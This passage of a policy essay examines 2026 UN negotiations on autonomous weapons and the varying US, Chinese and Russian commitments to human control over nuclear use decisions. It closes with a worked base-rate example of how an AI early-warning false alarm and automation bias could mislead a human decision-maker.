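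Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, still see a practical use for voluntary cooperation. They argue that armed forces are adopting AI now and want to know how to use it safely, while UN negotiations move slowly and may fall behind the technology. Without cooperation, each country relies on its own patchy policies and cannot learn from the others. They suggest that middle powers use the REAIM summits to continue some of the Declaration's work, whether or not the United States and China take part. That seems the most realistic way to save what Dean was promoting, though it could leave out the countries whose conduct matters most.

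### The Geneva talks in 2026

In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Support for starting negotiations then grew. In September 2025, 42 states told the expert group that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its chair's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

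On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a report by consensus. It contains elements for a future agreement but leaves open whether that agreement should be binding. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the elements. Under them, forces should use autonomous weapons within a responsible human chain of command, place suitable limits on targets, duration and area, and be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. States should guard against bias and automation bias, and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. A weapon falls outside the description of autonomous weapons if the person planning or carrying out an attack decides on the specific target and the timing.

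Much of this resembles the Political Declaration, which also has provisions on the chain of command, automation bias and deactivation. The Declaration may not have influenced the report, though, since the United States and its allies had been promoting similar ideas in Geneva for years. Austria told the other delegations that the result was well below its expectations and that a few states had forced important deletions at the last minute. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the group had not agreed on specific bans, including one on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict.

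The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. The United States proposed a non-binding text, arguing that states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol.

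| | Text | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Non-binding | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven-state proposal | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Decision | Legal status left open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The expert group will now write a full text and recommend whether it should be binding, which is some progress because its previous task was only to list elements. But the group still works by consensus, so any of the objectors can block a recommendation for a protocol. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls the outcome a "significant achievement",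 while Stop Killer Robots complains of a "watered-down mandate", according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The Political Declaration probably did little to delay a treaty. Russia never endorsed it and opposed binding rules anyway, and Austria led one of its working groups while campaigning for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's suspicion of voluntary measures fits the American proposal of November 2026 better, because the United States offered that non-binding text as the alternative to a protocol. Both administrations have opposed a treaty, but only Dean's ran its own voluntary programme alongside the Geneva talks.

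Treaty supporters could also go through the UN General Assembly, which can adopt a treaty text by majority vote. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Just Security had predicted in February that if the review conference did not agree to negotiate, there would be loud calls to use the Assembly, and states would then be unlikely to accept a second formal process on military AI in general. In that case, a treaty on weapons could push aside work on the broader rules Dean wanted.

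## Dean's call for human control over nuclear use

According to the U.S. State Department transcript, Colin Clark asked Dean about the "AI kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and about the speed of cyber attacks. Dean replied that a decision on "nuclear employment" "would only be made by a human being", and added, "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI." He said the United States had stated this publicly with Britain and France, and that a similar statement from China and Russia would be "very welcomed in a P5 context".

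Nuclear employment means using a nuclear weapon, as opposed to owning one or stationing it somewhere. The Japan Times blurred this distinction by reporting that the appeal was about decisions on "deploying" nuclear weapons. It also wrote that Washington had committed to humans having "total control" over them, but Dean promised only that a person would make the decision to use them. He did not say which person. American doctrine gives that decision to the president, but a general could make it without breaking the pledge as Dean worded it.

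The answer does not cover conventional weapons, cyber operations, or AI that helps people decide, such as software that detects a missile launch, estimates what an adversary intends, or lists possible responses.

Clark's point about cyber attacks was more relevant to nuclear weapons than Dean's answer suggests. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts warned about an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network. Washington or Beijing might then have minutes to determine whether the other government had attacked it. Both governments could keep Dean's pledge, with a human making any decision to use nuclear weapons, and still go to war by mistake.

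### The 2022 pledge and the missing clause

Dean was restating a commitment from 2022, when the United States, Britain and France submitted a UN working paper on responsible practices for nuclear-weapon states. Shanahan (2025) quotes the key sentence, which does not mention AI, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Citing long-standing policy, the three governments promised to keep people involved in, and in control of, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons.

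Dean's version adds AI but drops "informing and executing". "Informing" covers the warnings and intelligence that reach a leader, and "executing" covers the people who carry out the order. If China and Russia had copied Dean's sentence, they would therefore have promised less than the other three had. He probably didn't intend the difference, since he was answering a question aloud and referred to the earlier commitment.

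The February 2023 version of the Political Declaration contained almost the same sentence as the working paper. The three governments wrote in the paper that they "will" maintain human control, and the Declaration changed this to say that states "should" maintain it. The November 2023 text, which other countries endorsed, does not mention nuclear weapons or the systems that command them. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, points out the omission but gives no reason for it. The US government is not known to have explained it.

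Because of the deletion, Dean was promoting two separate things at the briefing, the Political Declaration and a promise about nuclear weapons. China could have agreed to either without the other, and it made the nuclear promise without joining the Declaration.

### The replies from China and Russia

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, six months after Dean's briefing. According to the American summary of the meeting, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). This wording is very close to what Dean had requested, and China's leader agreed to it. There is no evidence that Dean's appeal brought it about. Like Dean's sentence, it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and it was a non-binding understanding between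 two countries, not a P5 statement.

Russia is not known to have made a matching statement. The best evidence of its position is a vote in the UN First Committee on 6 November 2025, on a resolution about the risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Klare describes the resolution as the General Assembly's first attempt to deal with these risks. It called on nuclear-armed states to take immediate steps to ensure that humans, not machines, have ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons, and encouraged UN members to study the dangers together.

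The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against it, though the United States had been promising human control since 2022.

A government that doesn't want machines to launch its missiles may still vote against such a text because it dislikes another paragraph or doesn't want the UN involved in its nuclear forces at all. Klare quotes an American objection to "centralized control" over AI, but that objection concerned the broader resolution on military AI that the committee approved the same day, so the reason for the US vote on this text is unclear. Even so, Washington can hardly press Moscow to affirm the principle of human control at the UN after both voted against a text that contained it.

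The United States and China returned to the subject in September 2026, when Xi visited Donald Trump at the White House. The Chinese summary said that AI "must be kept under human control". This is broader than the 2024 wording because it applies to all AI, but vaguer because it does not mention nuclear weapons. The American summary announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI, with the next exchange due by November 2026. It also announced a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents.

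Lonergan notes that neither arrangement includes a means of verification or enforcement. She compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that helped rivals understand each other and so made accidental war less likely. The incident channel could help in the case that worried the American and Chinese experts, because a government that found an AI system in its command network could at least ask the other side about it.

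The P5 have not issued the joint statement Dean wanted. In May 2026, the five-yearly review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. That September, Kimball (2026) complained in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the nuclear-weapon states had held no sustained discussions on how each would put the principle of human control into practice. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) adds that governments find it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own, but have made no formal commitment to renounce one. Four of the P5 have accepted the principle of human control in some form, and Russia appears to be the exception.

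### American law and policy since the briefing

The Biden administration wrote the fuller version of the pledge into its own rules on 24 October 2024, when it issued National Security Memorandum 25, on AI in national security, and a framework of detailed rules for government agencies. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) reports that agencies could not use AI to remove a human in the loop from "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Agencies could seek waivers from some of the framework's other rules, but not from this one. Breaking Defense (2024) called the provision a reaffirmation of long-standing policy, though it was more explicit than either the 2022 pledge or Dean's answer.

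Congress acted soon afterwards, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls it the first American law on AI in nuclear weapons systems. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says the measure ensures that final authorisation remains "firmly under human control".

The text of U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* is more modest. In one part, a non-binding opinion called a "sense of Congress", Congress says that AI could help secure early-warning networks and model how weapons work, provided that it does not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise. In the other part, Congress states a policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution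 of decisions by the President".

The section sets no penalty and does not require reports to Congress. It protects human action in carrying out the president's decision and assumes that the president made it. It does not require a person to check the information the decision is based on. Its advantage over Biden's framework is that a president cannot repeal it alone.

On 5 June 2026, Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". Biden's officials had issued the framework to accompany that memorandum, so Trump probably rescinded the nuclear ban too. The public text of the new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. It requires AI systems to be controllable, defined as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is weaker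 than requiring a human in the loop, because an operator can monitor and correct a system without approving its actions in advance.

The memorandum ordered a classified annex within 90 days, and that annex may contain a new version of the nuclear ban. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) justifies the repeal by arguing that Biden's rules burdened the adoption of AI and made the armed forces dependent on single suppliers, neither of which concerns nuclear launch decisions.

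There is also no sign that the administration wants AI to make those decisions. Shanahan quotes General Anthony Cotton, then the commander of American nuclear forces, who told senators in March 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity than change in the new memorandum as a whole. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Vinh Nguyen, he pointed out that the memorandum still makes commanders responsible for how their forces use AI. He also questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry it out.

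Even if nothing has changed in practice, removing a public ban is a mistake if the aim is to reassure other countries. Chinese and Russian officials, who could read Biden's rule, cannot read a classified annex.

Congress may restore part of it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for 2027 that would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The ban would make Dean's sentence US law. The draft would still allow AI in nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. Liang (2026) judged that summer, in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, that the committee's rules on military AI faced an uncertain path through Congress.

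### What a pledge can do

A government gives up very little by pledging that a human will decide, because the pledge doesn't rule out any tool it has admitted wanting. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision-making. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, was less confident a year later and described the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces as racing to integrate AI tools into nuclear command.

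Such a promise can also prevent dangerous guesses about a rival's plans. Shanahan argues that it could be destabilising if a state even appears to be reducing human oversight of its nuclear weapons. A government that thinks its rival has automated part of its launch process may fear a faster attack and be readier to strike first in a crisis. A public denial could calm that fear, even if the rival never had any such plan. Shanahan therefore wants the leaders of all nuclear-armed states to make clear statements about human control.

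The denial only helps if the other side believes it, and nobody can check whether it is true. Inspectors under New START could count missiles and launchers. To verify a pledge about AI, they would need to examine the software inside a rival's command system, which any state would be very reluctant to allow, and engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. Supporters can argue, probably correctly, that leaders have their own reasons to keep the decision, since few would want to let a machine start a nuclear war. But in that case self-interest keeps the weapons under human control, and the pledge only makes this public.

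Kimball has a different complaint. He calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, partly because governments have agreed no definitions and no way to hold one another to account. The American texts alone differ on which stages of a nuclear decision they cover:

| Text | Informing the decision | Making it | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 pledge | Yes | Implied | Yes |
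| Dean's answer, May 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Biden's framework, October 2024 | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Biden–Xi agreement, November 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638 | No | Assumed | Yes |
| Senate draft for 2027 | No | Yes | No |

China has accepted only the narrowest version of the commitment to human control. None of the texts defines how much time, information or freedom to refuse a person needs for a decision to count as human. Dean's wording would cover both a president who spends a week questioning advisers and one who has four minutes and a single recommendation.

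### A false alarm with a human in charge

Suppose two nuclear powers are in a crisis, and one uses AI to sort signals from its warning satellites. The software detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 checks when there is no attack. The chance of a real attack at any check is one in 10,000.

In ten million checks there would be 1,000 real attacks. The software would detect 990 of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of its alerts would be real, even though the software is very accurate by ordinary standards. These figures are invented, but any warning system for a very rare event has this problem.

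One night the software reports a launch. The duty officer sees "99 percent" on the screen and takes it to mean that an attack is almost certainly under way. This is automation bias, and time pressure makes it worse. She looks for confirmation and finds an intelligence summary stating that the adversary has begun preparing its missiles. But a language model wrote that summary partly from the same faulty satellite data, so it does not independently confirm the launch. Shanahan warns that AI in ordinary intelligence systems, outside NC3, can indirectly influence a nuclear decision in this way without the leader knowing that any AI was involved.

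The officer reports an attack with high confidence. The country's plans allow it to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles land, so the president has only a few minutes. Planning software supplies a list of possible strikes, and the president chooses one. The list does not include telephoning the other government or waiting for the radars to confirm the launch. Kimball fears that such lists will leave out the more creative options a person might think of.

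A human made the decision, so the president has kept Dean's pledge and the one Biden and Xi agreed to. The 2022 wording is better because it covers the actions that inform the decision. But an official could argue that the duty officer's part in the process was enough human involvement.

Shanahan recommends that staff disclose any use of generative AI in the assessments behind nuclear options, which would have made the president's advisers more suspicious of the intelligence summary. Kimball suggests automatic "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear use. He also wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This change would probably help most, because people would have more time to catch both human and machine errors. But it is much harder to achieve than a pledge about AI, since governments would have to change how they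 intend to fight a nuclear war.

AI could still be useful in early warning. In the example, if better software cut false alarms to one in 100,000 checks, an alert would be right about 91 percent of the time instead of 9 percent. Shanahan accepts that AI could make nuclear powers safer in this way, but thinks the risks are likely to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly shortens the time for a decision or reduces the human role in it.
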